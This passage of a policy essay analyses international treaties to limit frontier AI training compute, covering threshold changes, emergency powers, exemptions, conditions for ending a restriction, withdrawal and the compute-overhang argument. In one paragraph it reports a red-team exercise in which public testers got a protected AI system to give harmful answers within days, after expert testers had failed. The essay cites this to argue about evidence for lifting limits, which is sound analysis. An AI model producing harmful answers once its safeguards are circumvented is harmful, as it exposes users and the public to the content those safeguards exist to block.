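Training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so officials could struggle to decide whether a paper on the subject is safety work or restricted research. If they prohibit too much, they delay the safety research that would let them lift the restriction.

The best combination depends on how fast methods keep improving once large runs have stopped. If they improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, lowering the threshold every few years would be enough, with little reason to restrict research. At a factor of ten, lower limits and smaller clusters would stop being effective within about two years. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some research restrictions. That is too pessimistic if the low estimate is right, since six months of progress would then have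 less effect than doubling compute. At the high estimate, it would have the effect of an almost eightfold increase. A government unsure of the rate could begin by ending public funding and publication of the most sensitive work, as Scher and colleagues also suggest.

### Who may change the limits

In MIRI's draft, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China, the council's initial members, can each veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council members agree on it. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, requires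 a broad majority to tighten its limits.

The emergency power is fast enough, because even if the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, it would fall by only about 29% in 30 days. The three-year reviews are far too slow for setting thresholds. Between two conferences, the compute needed would fall 27-fold at the low rate of 3-fold a year, and 216,000-fold at the high rate of 60-fold. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

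Deadlock is a greater danger than delay. If the Director-General lowered the limit and one of the two countries objected, the old limit would return by day 31. Automatic cuts would prevent this, for example by lowering the limit by a factor of three every year unless both countries agreed to keep it. Developers could then plan several years ahead. But if methods had stopped improving, five such cuts would reduce the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for no benefit. The draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits, so the agreement could include a rule cancelling a cut when those tests showed no improvement for the same compute.

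Developers also need protection from misuse of the emergency power. Suppose a company is halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP when the Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³. A 30-day interruption would be longer than the entire run on 512 H100s. The draft does not limit the size of an emergency change or bar the Director-General from repeating one. A safer clause would allow emergency changes only to tighten the limit, cap each change at a factor of ten, and require a council vote before a change could be repeated.

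Carve-outs are exceptions for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. They can permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either council member can veto a carve-out, so each could block the other's companies for commercial reasons.

An exception for a model that only analyses X-rays would be fairly easy to supervise. A model that reads patients' notes and answers doctors' questions is harder to classify, because it may be a general language model with some extra medical training. Exceptions should therefore depend on what data the developer uses and what the finished model can do outside medicine, rather than on the developer's stated purpose. Each exception should also have its own compute ceiling and an expiry date.

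### Ways to end a restriction

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. They also mention a single, internationally monitored development project as a possible condition.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a restriction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and finds that none has specific criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. The paper then grades possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit on accuracy (how well a condition tracks the real risk) and sovereignty (how much freedom each country keeps).

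| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

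These grades are one researcher's judgments, but they show why no condition is good enough alone. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the restriction to end on that date can also prepare by buying chips and planning large training runs. And a treaty may expire when its members are least able to agree on a replacement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran for ten years, received its only permitted extension, of five years, and expired in February 2026.

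A safety condition is closer to the purpose of the restriction but easier to misjudge. The paper describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An authority that had lifted its limits after the first result would have relied on a safeguard that soon failed.

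Requiring a period without incidents before lifting the restriction has another weakness, since someone who wanted to prolong the restriction could deliberately cause an incident. A period without incidents involving weak models would also reveal little about stronger ones. A council of experts could weigh such evidence, but governments might disagree with its priorities, such as how much weight it gives to unemployment compared with catastrophic risks.

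The paper recommends a five-year restriction, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the countries could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the restriction by two years or end it. This gives them time to learn, but the restriction apparently also ends if they cannot agree on an extension, so a country that wanted to resume large training runs would only have to reject every proposal. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues by default, so a country that benefits from it can prolong it indefinitely by refusing to relax it. People who fear an irreversible disaster will prefer to risk a halt that lasts too long, while those who expect large medical and economic benefits from AI will find that risk harder to accept.

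Raising a compute limit gradually reduces the harm from a mistaken decision. If an authority tripled a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP every six months, the sixth increase would take it past 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs by 2025. Inspectors could test new models after each increase, and the authority could halt further increases if the results were worrying. However, if training methods also improved threefold a year, each step would be equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute. The authority should therefore allow for better methods when it sets each increase, and developers should have to wait for test results before they use a new allowance. Even small steps offer limited protection if the first dangerous model shows no warning signs in tests.

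### Withdrawal by one country

Under MIRI's draft, a country may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender or disable its chipmaking machines and all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Other countries could still act against it afterwards, with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to develop superintelligence.

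*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. The paper would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

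A short notice period for withdrawal makes joining less risky, but it gives the remaining members little time to react when a country leaves. With 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, a former member could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within four months of leaving. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the other navies knew two years ahead that the limits would end.

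Forcing a departing country to surrender its chips would be much harder than making it wait. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not end its programme. The United States or China would be even harder to compel. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several countries. Such controls could work without the departing government's cooperation, but a rival could also use them in an unrelated dispute to shut down AI services that hospitals and companies depend on. Few governments are therefore likely to accept them.

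### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause argue that it could make AI more dangerous once the restriction is lifted. If chips and better methods accumulate while developers are barred from training large models, developers could then make several years of progress within months. Society would have less time to adapt than if capabilities had grown steadily. In February 2023, OpenAI gave a smaller compute overhang as one reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive sooner.

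The size of the jump depends on what else the restriction limits. Suppose the world has 15 million H100-equivalents when a five-year ban on large training runs begins, factories add 10 million a year, and no chips wear out. Suppose also that the largest developer always controls 1% of the chips, and that methods improve threefold a year unless governments stop the research.

| What governments stop besides large training runs | Chips after five years | Increase in the largest possible run | Increase including better methods |
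|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 million | 4.3-fold | About 1,050-fold |
| Chip production | 15 million | None | 243-fold |
| Research into better methods | 65 million | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Both | 15 million | None | None |

If only use is banned, the developer's share grows from 150,000 chips to 650,000, which the owner can use for inference until the ban ends. A ban on production prevents that growth. In this example, though, better methods contribute far more to the jump than extra chips do. Extra chips would account for more of it if chip production sped up or research slowed down.

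One reply is that without the restriction, developers would have made at least as much progress, but earlier and with less time for safety research. This answers the claim that a pause produces more dangerous AI, but not the concern about sudden change. It also depends on people using the extra time well.

Governments can lift the restriction less suddenly by raising the limit in steps, so that no developer may use all its accumulated chips at once. The optional limit on chip production in MIRI's draft would also help, while still leaving enough chips to replace old ones and expand approved uses modestly. Companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they could not use them for large training runs, although demand for inference could keep production high.

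Gradual steps work only if the restriction ends in an orderly way. If a major country withdrew or a new government repealed the law, developers could immediately use everything they had accumulated. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a restriction with weak political support. A cap on production would be most useful in that case, but it would make inference more expensive for everyone and so could weaken that support further.
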